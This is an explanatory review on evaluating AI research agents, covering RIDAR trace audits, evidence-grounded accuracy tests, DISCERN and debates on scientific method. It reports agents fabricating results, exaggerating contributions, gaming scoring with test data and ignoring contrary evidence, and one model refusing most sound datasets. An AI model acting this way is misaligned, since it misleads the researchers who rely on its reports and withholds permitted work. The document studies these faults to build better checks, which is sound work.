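
### Correcting an agent while it works

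*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits an agent's work both during and after the run. Auditing during the run gives the agent a chance to fix faults that a later audit could only record. The system looks for 14 kinds of violation, including invented citations, tuning on test data and exaggerated contributions.

In RIDAR's version for finished runs, one model reads the trace section by section and proposes violations, citing the lines that support each one. A second model from another company checks the proposals and searches for anything the first missed. Seventeen AI researchers had marked up 60 traces by hand. About 87% of RIDAR's findings matched a violation they had recorded, and RIDAR found 83% of the violations they recorded. These rates depend heavily on the second model, and with a weaker one RIDAR found only 54% of the recorded violations.

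Siow and colleagues then ran it on 300 new traces and got 3,964 findings, with at least one in 299 of the runs. If the precision was the same as in the test, about 500 of these findings were false alarms, or nearly two per run. At that rate, having a finding in almost every run is not very informative, but the average of 13 per run is harder to dismiss. Misleading reports and exaggerated contributions made up 58% of the findings.

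Siow and colleagues gave agents machine-learning contests from MLE-Bench with the test files accessible, and told the agents not to use those files to develop a method. RIDAR flagged misuse of the test data or gaming of the scoring in 88% of these runs.

RIDAR's version for live runs has a single model read the trace as it grows and send warnings to the working agent. When the agent tries to finish, RIDAR keeps the session open until the model has read the rest of the trace, and the agent can then revise its files. Across 60 pairs of runs on the same tasks, runs ended with an average of 9.4 violations with warnings and 14.9 without.

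In eight of the pairs, the run with warnings ended with more violations than the run without. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those eight runs. The live version had missed 57 of them, its warning did not arrive in time for seven, and the agent had only partly repaired the other three. Agents rarely ignored a warning that reached them.

The average may overstate the improvement. The model that issued the warnings also proposed the violations for the final count, so agents may have fixed mainly the faults that this model detects. More than half of the reduction came from citations and reporting, which an agent can often fix by rewriting the text. An agent that tuned its method on the test answers can disclose this, but its score will still be invalid.

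### What a score should punish

These studies often count very different faults together. An agent fabricates when it reports a number or a run that never existed. It makes a careless error when it did the work but describes it wrongly, such as by reporting 400 epochs instead of 320. It discloses a shortfall when it did less than the task required and says so in the paper.

The trace usually shows whether an agent disclosed a shortfall. It is less reliable for telling fabrication from carelessness, since an agent may have invented a number that is missing from the trace, or calculated it without saving it. Fabrication is more likely if the agent had already seen evidence against its claim, as when all nine robot runs crashed before the report claimed success. The direction of the errors also helps, because careless errors should make results look better about as often as worse. If 19 of an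 agent's 20 errors favoured its own method, carelessness would be a poor explanation, since a count that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 times.

Fabrication should fail a paper outright, since no benchmark gain can make up for results that don't exist. A paper with a careless error should lose points according to how much the error affects the conclusion. A seed count that is off by one may change nothing, but reporting the baseline's score as the new method's can reverse the finding. The strict version of *Into the Unknown* treats these errors alike, which is a reason to report the item-level rates beside it.

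An agent that discloses a shortfall should lose points for completeness, but not for honesty. On one materials-science problem, GPT-5.6 Sol admitted that its method had missed the efficiency target and done worse on all three additional materials. Lee and colleagues fairly criticise it for writing the paper instead of improving the method, but the paper would not mislead a reader about the result. If graders penalised this admission as heavily as a false claim of success, the agent would gain nothing by being honest. The text-only referees in the 936-agent project came close to doing this, objecting to disclosed weaknesses almost as often as to hidden ones.

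Disclosure doesn't make a weak conclusion stronger, though. On a plasma-physics problem, Claude Opus 4.8 set a test in advance and failed it at two of four points. It reported the failure, but then argued that the correct test was a different comparison, which three of the four points passed. The agent deserves credit for being honest about what it had done, but the second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the agent chose it after seeing the results.

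If a claim has no record to support it, it should earn no credit, and the agent should also lose points on completeness. Otherwise, an agent whose logs contradicted its paper could raise its score by deleting the logs. But a missing record should not count as fabrication, because it doesn't prove that the claim is false.

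## Whether the conclusion depends on the evidence

An agent can report its work honestly and give the right answer even when the data made no difference to that answer. In an example from *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, by Kate Zhang and Yuante Li, Claude Opus 5.5 had to say which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon dataset. The answer is PECAM1, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the files. The agent noticed that it was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks. An audit for false claims would have found no fault, because the agent said that the gene was missing.

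Relying on memory did no harm on this question, because PECAM1 is a well-known marker and the original data support it. But the score could mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the agent will do on a question nobody has answered. The agent can't remember an answer to such a question, and it may not be able to rule out the alternatives. If it expects a particular result and ignores data that contradict it, it will miss the discovery.

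### Removing or reversing the data

Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark drawn from published studies of gene activity in single cells. For each question, they fixed a reference statistic in advance. For the tendon question, this statistic was how much more active each gene is in endothelial cells than in all other cells. They then altered the data and recomputed the statistic to confirm what each version of the data supported.

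The withdrawn version removes the evidence for the right answer, such as the PECAM1 data. The reversed version supports a different option. For the tendon question, it swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that PAX7 appears to mark endothelial cells. A neutral version only reorders the data and renames the samples, which shows how often answers change even though the evidence is the same.

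Three Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Neutral edits to the data changed their answers no more often than a rerun did. After the evidence needed to settle the question was withdrawn, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In these runs, they said only 35% of the time that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and even then they usually gave the benchmark's answer. When the data supported another option, the agents chose it in 61% of runs.

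Zhang and Li combine these results in a measure they call evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA. Let $a(E)$ be the agent's answer on the original data $E$, and $c^*$ the answer key. $E_w$ is the withdrawn version, $E_r$ the reversed version, and $c'$ the option that the reversed data support. Then

$$
\text{EGA}=\Pr\big[\,a(E)=c^*\ \text{and}\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \text{or}\ \text{flag}(E_w)\big)\ \text{and}\ a(E_r)=c'\,\big],
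$$

where $\text{flag}(E_w)$ means that the agent stated that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. An agent therefore gets credit for a correct answer only if it also reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it points elsewhere. For the Claude agents, EGA was 41%.

On the tendon question, the agent was correct in all 16 runs with the original data. It also flagged the withdrawn data and chose PAX7 with the reversed data in only three cases, so accuracy was 100% and EGA was 19%. The table gives the results for all 18 questions.

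| Agent's model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after withdrawal | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead comes from runs where it changed its answer after the evidence was withdrawn but didn't say that anything was missing, and those changes could be guesses. Under a stricter version of EGA, which requires the agent to flag the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

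### When memory competes with the data

Sticking to a remembered answer can be reasonable. In one reversed dataset, Zhang and Li moved the readings for RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. A biologist might well do the same, and would be right to suspect the file. Remembering the study is also a fair way to answer the tendon question, since it concerns which marker researchers had used. A low EGA therefore partly reflects how often agents refuse to believe doctored data.

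Sensible distrust doesn't explain most of the result, though. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than other reversals (67%). The multiple-choice format explains much of the credit after withdrawal. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, this credit fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose the new option when the data were intact.

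They also replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, and the agents followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The agents can evidently analyse the data, and mostly do when they have no remembered answer to rely on. The 41% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for new questions on which an agent has no expectation. It is more relevant to questions on which the agent has a firm but wrong expectation.

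A grader can't measure how much an agent's conclusion depends on the evidence from a single run, however carefully they read the trace. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answer on the original data, but only one might change its answer if the data changed. A grader who sees only the original runs has to give both the same score.

LLM judges that read the trace did no better than the benchmark's own scoring. When a Claude judge had the answer key and standard instructions, it scored a run that followed the reversed data above one that ignored it in only about 12% of cases. This rose to 83% when the instructions said that matching the key was not enough. A method score that relies on an answer key can therefore fail to detect that an agent ignored its data, just as an outcome score can.

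### Coding what the agents wrote

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for ignored evidence in the agents' written reasoning. Their figure of 68% comes from a sample of about 620 traces rather than all 25,000 runs, and every agent in the sample wrote out its thoughts between actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also coded the traces. It first labelled the steps in each trace, for example as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a judgement. It then drew links between them, such as a result that contradicts a hypothesis, and supported each label and link with a quotation. The researchers searched these diagrams for patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later judgement or hypothesis. In 26% of traces, contrary evidence led the agent to adopt a new hypothesis.

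Some failures are obvious. In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an unknown compound from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its favoured candidate and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but soon submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

The percentages are harder to interpret because longer traces give an agent more chances to ignore evidence. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, a trace counted towards the 68% if the agent did so at least once. If an agent overlooks each result 5% of the time, independently, it will overlook at least one in 79% of traces with thirty results. This may be why Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120b.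 Sonnet 4.5 also revised its hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of traces, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120b.

The coding instructions may also have inflated the count. The coder had to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence without a link counted as ignored. The coder also saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a link when the agent used evidence much later. Three experts checked the coding of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of it, but noticing a missing link is harder than confirming a recorded one.

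The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis, so it also doesn't measure open-mindedness. An agent whose first idea was right had no reason to change it. The 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces that contained a contradiction the agent never resolved are a more direct sign of trouble.

An agent's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted by Science News, compares reading it to being a fitness trainer on the phone who hears a client grunting but can't tell whether the client is doing any crunches. An agent may also use a result that it never mentions.

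Ríos-García and colleagues found some evidence that the trace influences the answer. They started new runs from partial records of old ones. In two sets of chemical identification tasks, starting from a nearly complete record of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less. But the replayed steps included tool outputs as well as the agent's thoughts, so the experiment can't show that the written reasoning was responsible.

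*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by separating how someone arrives at an idea from how they justify it. On this view, the reader needs a chain of evidence that people can check, but doesn't need to know the agent's real train of thought.

### A right result with a wrong explanation

That chain also has to support the explanation, which can be wrong even when the result is right. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026), a position paper from an ICML workshop, describes 28 runs in which an agent worked with a particle-physics simulation. The simulation models a detector in ice that records photons from muons and electrons, and the agent had to find out whether the photons' arrival times could tell the two particles apart.

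The share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first is a good measure, and it is higher for muons. Without hints, none of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents chose it. Three computed a similar measure, the share of photons that arrive in the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration. At 10 metres, this separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial flash.

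The agents' own data contradicted this. The share of light arriving in the first nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. The agents' measure mostly reflected how many photons each event had. Electron events had about eight times as many photons as muon events, so a few late photons stretched the duration and left most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons, the measure averaged 0.51 for both.

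A grader who tested the measure only at 10 metres would have passed it. Eulig found results that looked right but had a wrong explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models. These counts show that the fault exists, but not how common it is, because they come from one simulation, older models and one person's coding.

Eulig proposes scoring an agent separately on outcome, mechanism and honesty. The outcome score measures whether the result is correct. The mechanism score measures whether the explanation is correct under all the conditions the agent claims it covers. The honesty score measures whether the agent states its limits and changes its mind when the data contradict it. An agent would have to reach a threshold on all three before anyone trusted it as a co-author.

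One run illustrates why honesty and mechanism need separate scores. Eulig had planted a false claim about electrons in the instructions, and the agent tested and rejected it. The agent then defended its preferred measure by saying that muon photons naturally spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

To catch such errors, Eulig turns the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions that the agent did not use to support it, and compares the prediction with the simulation. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim. This flagged four of the seven cases. Eulig exposed the other three by recomputing the share in the first nanosecond, which requires already knowing the right measure. Since Eulig designed both checks after finding the cases, the results don't show how well the checks would work on new ones. A correct prediction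 can't prove an explanation, because a wrong explanation may lead to the same prediction.

### DISCERN's measures of working style

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) divides scientific judgement more finely. Its benchmark has 203 life-science tasks in which agents check data for faults, verify analyses and propose hypotheses. It averages the scores for these abilities into an overall result. It also reports an agent's working style, which includes whether the agent accepts sound data, follows evidence against its stated expectation, responds to criticism and uses a lot of computing. It does not add the style measures together.

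A combined score could hide weaknesses like those of GPT-6 Astra. Astra had the highest overall result of the eight models, at 78.1 out of 100, but accepted only one of eight sound datasets. It proposed a hypothesis in only one of 20 eligible cases, and in none of those where the evidence contradicted its expectation. Kimi K3 proposed one that followed the evidence in 92% of such cases. Astra still scored well because the rubric gives partial credit for a justified refusal.

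Combining these measures into one number would require deciding how much caution is good, and that depends on the case. Huang and colleagues had altered some of the contradictory evidence, so distrusting it was sometimes reasonable. On a separate set of nuclear-decay tasks, Astra did follow evidence that contradicted its expectation.

The style measures also show that agents sometimes notice a problem without fully acting on it, much as in the tendon example. In 425 evaluations, an agent got full marks for recognising a flaw in an analysis, but in 126 of these (30%) it got only half marks for adjusting its conclusions to match.

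How well an agent judges evidence seems to depend on the field. Huang and colleagues measured how consistent the models' rankings were across eight fields, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings average about 0.13. Rankings by computing use scored between 0.89 and 0.95, while rankings by evidence judgement and hypothesis behaviour scored between 0.09 and 0.57. Some of this inconsistency comes from small samples. With eight sound datasets per model, even the gap between Astra's one acceptance and Claude Opus 5's five could be due to chance.

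### Harder tests of the outcome

People who put outcomes first can also cite much of this evidence. Zhang and Li's measure depends only on how the agent responds when the data change, and Eulig's check compares a claim with a simulation under new conditions. Both can expose reasoning that would fail on a new problem, even if the agent's written reasoning doesn't accurately describe how it reached its answer.

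Grading the reasoning directly can also penalise good work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic judge to look for shortcuts, such as guessing or numerical search, in answers to hard science questions. The judge flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers and found them.

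Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was a test of number theory. That is a fair complaint about an exam, but a researcher who needed the primes would have no reason to object, because anyone can multiply them to check the answer and no other set of primes has the same product. The judge also agreed with experts only about 75% of the time.

An evaluator can instead test the agent on laws it cannot have read about. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took published formulas from 118 research problems, changed their structure, and built a simulator for each new law. The agent chose its own experiments and tried to infer the law. A judge gave half marks for finding the published form and full marks for the complete altered one. GPT-6 averaged 72%, and the next two models 59% and 58%. An agent that recited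 the published formula every time would get 50%, so most of the models found little of the new structure.

Free exploration was even harder. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) had models explore simulated worlds with altered physical laws, without a research task or hints about what had changed. Only one of the twelve models made any discoveries.

Evaluators have to choose outcome tests carefully, because a bad formula can predict held-out data accurately. In the project with altered laws, agents also had to improve on published formulas using real data. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. The judge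 tested validity by probing each formula and reading its code, so even this check was of the agent's claim and not its reasoning.

These tests require someone who controls the data or the simulator and can pay for extra runs. The edits must also leave no clues. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents found a file name left in a compressed file's header and worked out from it that they had swapped some data.

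An evaluator may be unable to build a reversed dataset for a question with no known answer, because that requires knowing what the altered data should show. The evaluator can more easily remove the evidence by shuffling the data to break the relationship under study, as Miao and colleagues did with immigration and welfare attitudes, and then run the agent again. If the agent reports the same finding over several shuffles, the finding doesn't depend on that relationship in the data. If the finding disappears, the agent was at least responding to the evidence, though it may still have analysed it badly.

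## Which rules of method, and whether they can be scored

Most of the checks described so far come from psychology, economics and machine learning, where researchers estimate effects from samples. An evaluator who applied them to every science would fail some sound work, because different fields guard against different errors.

### What different fields require

| Work | Main protection against a false claim | Usual standard for success |
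|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Random assignment of patients, and a main outcome registered in advance | A p-value below 5% on that outcome |
| Search for a new particle | Blind analysis | A signal of five sigma |
| Machine-learning paper | Comparison with rival methods on held-out data | A higher score, sometimes with error bars |
| Mathematical proof | Each step follows from earlier ones | No errors |

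In a blind analysis, physicists hide the part of the data where a new particle would show up. They use simulations and the rest of the data to decide how to select events, and only then look at the hidden part. Like preregistration, this stops them from choosing an analysis because of the result it gives, but it also works on data that already exist.

A five-sigma signal is five standard deviations above what the background would produce on average. If there is no particle, the chance of seeing a signal that strong in a given place is about 1 in 3.5 million. Physicists require five sigma partly because they look in many places. In a search of 1,000 independent places, a 5% threshold would produce about 50 false signals. At five sigma, only about one such search in 3,500 would produce a false signal.

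A drug trial usually tests one treatment on one main outcome, so it needs less of this protection. At 80% power, raising the usual threshold to five sigma would require more than four times as many patients, and people would wait longer for drugs that work. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that the balance between false positives and missed effects depends on values and resources as well as statistics.

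A field's own customs can also be too lax. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) write in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers typically expect a new method to be compared with enough competing methods, and expect ablations and some statistical analysis, which may be only error bars. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* argues that researchers who develop such methods often confuse exploring with confirming, and publish too few comparisons of existing methods. A rubric based on what machine-learning papers normally do would have the same weakness.

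Two rules hold in all four fields. Researchers must not invent results, and readers must be able to trace each claim to its support, whether that is a patient record, a detector reading, a log file or an earlier lemma. Most other rules depend on the field. For example, preregistering a proof would be pointless, and astronomers can't follow a rule that requires repeating the experiment when the event they study is a supernova.

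### Five norms and six kinds of rigour

Thais and colleagues, mainly physicists and philosophers, think the sciences share more than these two requirements. They propose that developers use five norms to design and evaluate AI systems for science. They regard the norms as universal but expect each field to define them in its own way. For example, a result in particle physics or chemistry is verifiable if another laboratory can repeat the experiment, while in astronomy or climate science it is verifiable if independent lines of evidence agree.

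Olteanu and colleagues start from the choices researchers make. They distinguish six facets of rigour: epistemic (background knowledge), normative (values and customs), conceptual (the concepts under study), methodological (methods), reporting (the presentation of findings) and interpretative (the conclusions drawn). The table shows roughly how the two schemes match.

| Norm | What it requires | Nearest facets of rigour |
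|---|---|---|
| Traceability | A chain of inference links each claim to evidence | Reporting, interpretative |
| Coherence | The work agrees with itself and with established knowledge, or points out the conflict | Epistemic |
| Verifiability | Others can check the result against nature and prior knowledge | Methodological |
| Calibration | The stated uncertainty is accurate | Methodological, reporting |
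| Intelligibility | Scientists can question the result, reason with it and see where it stops applying | No close match |

Intelligibility has no close match because it concerns what scientists can do with a result, not how careful its author was. Thais and colleagues include it because they see understanding as the aim of science. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins but does not explain why proteins fold as they do. An agent could follow every rule of its field and still fail to meet this standard.

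The six facets also cover some faults that the norms mostly miss. A researcher who measures how often a model "hallucinates" may mean that it contradicts known facts, that it departs from the text it was given, or that it writes nonsense. Unless the researcher says which, readers won't know what the numbers measure, even if they are traceable and well calibrated. Epistemic rigour also covers the choice of question. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of studies that try to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Good statistics can't fix such a study, because it rests on the unjustified assumption that faces reveal character.

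Neither scheme is ready to use as a score. Olteanu and colleagues say they want to support debate, not prescribe rigid criteria. Thais and colleagues leave open how to turn abstract norms into tests for particular fields, and what to do when two principles conflict.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend doubted that any list of rules could be both universal and useful. In *Against Method* (1975), he argues that scientists have broken every rule of method at some time, however plausible the rule, and that progress depended on these violations. His examples include the Copernican revolution, atomism and the wave theory of light. He adds that since we don't know what the world is like, we can't know in advance which rules will help us find out.

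Feyerabend's main case is Galileo. Opponents of Copernicus pointed out that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. If the Earth were turning, they argued, the tower would move away while the stone fell. This was a good refutation under the theory of motion accepted at the time. Galileo kept the idea that the Earth turns and changed the theory of motion to fit it. He also relied on the telescope without a theory of why it should show the sky accurately, and early observations with it were blurred and contradictory. A grader in 1610 who gave points for validated instruments and agreement with established evidence would have preferred Galileo's opponents.

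Feyerabend thought that all rules of method have limited validity, not that they are worthless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. "Anything goes" is the useless rule left for someone who insists on a rule without exceptions.

The usual answer is to separate how a scientist finds an idea from how the scientist justifies it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification, and Karl Popper made a similar distinction. On this view, Galileo was free to pursue an idea that the evidence seemed to refute, and the rules of method applied only when he asked others to believe it.

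Philosophers dispute the distinction between discovery and justification. Feyerabend wanted to abolish it because he thought it played no part in scientific practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes other critics, such as Norwood Hanson, who argued that the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis worth pursuing is a kind of reasoning that can be done well or badly. Some philosophers add a stage between discovery and justification, in which scientists develop an idea before they can test it properly. Rules can do harm at this stage. A strict rule to drop any approach that fails a test would have rewarded the agent that gave up on a drift detector after six small experiments.

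When an agent tests an idea on the same data that suggested it, a grader cannot judge the test separately from the search that led to the idea, because the search affects how much the test proves.

Feyerabend's historical cases are also a selective sample, because people remember the rule-breakers who turned out to be right. The cases show that breaking a rule can be necessary, but not how often it succeeds. He stressed that people can tell a revolutionary from a charlatan only in hindsight. Scorers can't make that distinction when the work appears, but they can require authors to say which rules they broke, so that others can decide whether to follow up the idea. Even this requirement would have counted against Galileo as Feyerabend describes him, since he concealed how much he was changing and used propaganda to persuade people.

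### Reform rules that lack a proof

Statisticians have a narrower objection. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, complain that reformers often go straight from an idea to a policy. They want reformers to define their terms, state the claim mathematically, prove it or test it by simulation, and work out its limits before anyone makes it a rule. They apply this standard to three popular claims, which are that reproducibility separates science from non-science, that researchers must not use data twice, and that exploratory research involves poor statistics. (They use "reproducibility" for what this reference calls replication.)

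They prove that some true results almost never replicate and that some false ones almost always do. If a questionnaire's scores contain as much random error as real variation in the trait it measures, a simple regression on those scores will show about half the trait's true effect. Larger studies with the same questionnaire will agree more and more closely on that wrong figure. In one of their simulations, measurement error was so large that studies consistently found no effect although the true effect was large. An agent that earned points only for replicable findings could exploit this by choosing noisy measures and reporting no effect.

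Devezer and colleagues point out that even the ordinary t-test uses data twice, because it estimates both the average and the noise from the same sample. The test is valid because its threshold allows for this. A test of a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data can be valid for the same reason. If a researcher sees which of two groups scored higher and then runs a one-sided test in that direction at 5%, the false-positive rate is 10%. Halving the threshold to 2.5% brings the rate back to 5%. They conclude that valid inference doesn't require preregistration, and that a strictly followed plan can give invalid results if it assumes the wrong statistical model.

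The title of one critical reply, *The Torture of Straw Men*, accuses them of attacking positions that nobody holds. But they quote reformers who wrote of a "statistical law" that data may be used only once for testing hypotheses, so at least one of their targets was real.

A mathematical correction for earlier choices works only if the grader knows what those choices were, and an author can hide them. A preregistered plan, a complete trace and replays of the agent each reduce how much the grader has to take on trust.

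### A change of plan that a rigid rubric would fail

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training recipe raises a model's accuracy. It has 100 runs of the old recipe on file and enough compute for 20 runs of the new one. It registered a plan to compare the averages with an ordinary t-test, which assumes that scores vary equally under both recipes. When the runs finish, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point under the old recipe and 3 points under the new one.

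The planned test combines the two groups to estimate the noise, so the estimate comes mostly from the 100 steady runs and understates how much the 20 new ones vary. Welch's t-test estimates the noise in each group separately. The table compares the two tests for a measured gain of 0.9 points.

| | Planned test | Welch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated standard error of the gain | 0.37 points | 0.68 points |
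| p-value | 0.017 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate at a 5% threshold | About 28% | About 5% |

The agent switches to Welch's test, reports both results, and concludes that it has no clear evidence of a gain. If the rubric scores only whether the agent ran the registered test, the agent fails. Another agent that followed the plan and announced a discovery would pass, even though its test gives a false positive more than a quarter of the time when the recipe has no effect.

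Under a better rubric, the grader would check whether the agent disclosed the change and whether the reason for it depended on the result. Here the reason was the spread of the scores, which for normally distributed data carries no information about the difference between the averages. The grader can confirm the false-positive rates by simulating recipes with no true difference. The change also made a significant result non-significant, so the agent probably didn't make it to get significance. If the change had instead lowered the p-value from 0.20 to 0.017, the grader should check in the trace whether the agent had already seen the first p-value, and ask for new runs if it had. The agent could have avoided the problem by registering Welch's test from the start.

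Plans also change for reasons that graders can't assess with a statistical test. The AI research institute Ai2 notes that an experiment may give an unexpected result, a new paper may change what researchers know, or a scientist may decide to add a dataset. A grader needs to know the field to tell a sensible change from a convenient one.

### Checklists and the judges who apply them

For each facet of rigour, Olteanu and colleagues ask whether the author has stated a choice clearly and whether that choice is appropriate. A grader can often answer the first question just by reading the paper, so checklists tend to focus on it. An agent can then satisfy the checklist without doing better research.

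An agent could satisfy an item that requires error bars by training one model, testing it on 1,600 questions and reporting an error of 1 point. That figure accounts only for which questions happened to be in the test. If accuracy varies by 3 points from one training run to the next, the error bar is much too narrow. The agent could also report every metric it can compute. Olteanu and colleagues criticise this "kitchen sink" approach because it avoids the question of which metric suits the problem.

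A checklist can also miss good practice. Olteanu and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Geiger and colleagues that researchers in fields with settled standards follow those standards more often but mention doing so less. If that is right, a score based on what papers state would underrate those fields. The same score could overrate agents, because a language model can easily write that it followed every rule. Many papers in *Into the Unknown* claimed work that the agent had not completed.

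Evaluators often have an LLM judge apply the rubric, which adds errors of its own. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that simple classifiers trained only on the text of rubrics, without the answers, could partly predict a judge's scores. Even a perfect judge's scores would be partly predictable this way, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. It is more worrying that the judges often failed to change their verdict when Bagaria and colleagues reversed either the answer or the criterion.

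Exam grading provides evidence on the other side. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had a good rubric, and that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. But nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer, which an open research question does not have. The results therefore support using LLM judges to check known answers much more than to decide whether a change of plan was sensible.

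An evaluator who validates a judge on human papers also can't assume that it will grade agents' papers equally well. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a judge built on GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer. Measured against one expert's grades, the judge itself scored 0.60 on answers written by people and 0 on answers written by language models, where 0.5 was a pass. Human grades are not a firm standard either, since graders in the study often differed by the equivalent of several grade points.

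Choosing the judge with the most repeatable scores doesn't help much either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that agreed only weakly with a human panel's. Another study it cites found that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge. An evaluator can also test a judge directly on faulty and corrected versions of the same paper, as the 936-agent project did.

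Even an accurate judge can score a paper only on what the rubric contains. When Lee and colleagues checked their grading against the original scientists' opinions, they also asked about qualities outside the rubrics, to learn what separates a passing paper from good science.

### What scientists want to verify

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026) describes interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 sorted their concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The sample is small and came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews can show what some scientists worry about but not how common each worry is.

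Several of the scientists said they check an agent's answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle mistakes, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it used the method they asked for, and which files it opened.

The five norms of Thais and colleagues do not include privacy or accountability, although their paper discusses accountability as a matter for institutions. An agent that reads confidential patient files without permission may still reach a true and traceable conclusion. Scientists object to this for the patients' sake, so a better finding can't make up for the breach. Such rules also vary between fields. A laboratory agent has to observe temperature limits and account for the toxicity of its materials, which hardly matter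 for an agent that analyses old election results.

Ai2 suggests tests for some of these concerns and wants scientists to help define them. A literature-review benchmark could measure whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence, and a coding benchmark could record whether it opens files outside its authorised scope. The tests are still proposals, and Ai2 builds research agents itself. The coding test needs less judgement, because a program can compare the files an agent opened with a list of permitted ones. To score a literature review, someone who knows the field first has to decide which studies contradict the claim and which of those are good enough to matter.

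## What agents learn from each kind of reward

Scoring an agent on a benchmark doesn't change the agent, but using the score in training affects how it works from then on. Rewards affect how scientists work in a similar way, because universities hire and promote them partly for how much they publish.

### Publication as a reward

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that rewarding publications spreads poor methods even if no scientist cheats or plans to cut corners. Research meets the three conditions for natural selection: methods vary between laboratories, some methods lead to more publications and so to more jobs, and students and rivals copy the methods of successful laboratories.

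They built a model to check that this reasoning works. Each simulated laboratory has its own statistical power, its own level of effort, and its own tendency to repeat earlier studies. More effort prevents false positives but leaves time for fewer studies. If $w$ is the power and $e$ the effort, the false-positive rate is

$$
a=\frac{w}{1+(1-w)e}.
$$

In the simulation, a laboratory with 80% power has a false-positive rate of 5% at an effort of 75 and 67% at an effort of 1. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to found new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Old laboratories close at the same rate as new ones open. All the scientists are honest, yet effort falls over the generations because careless laboratories publish more.

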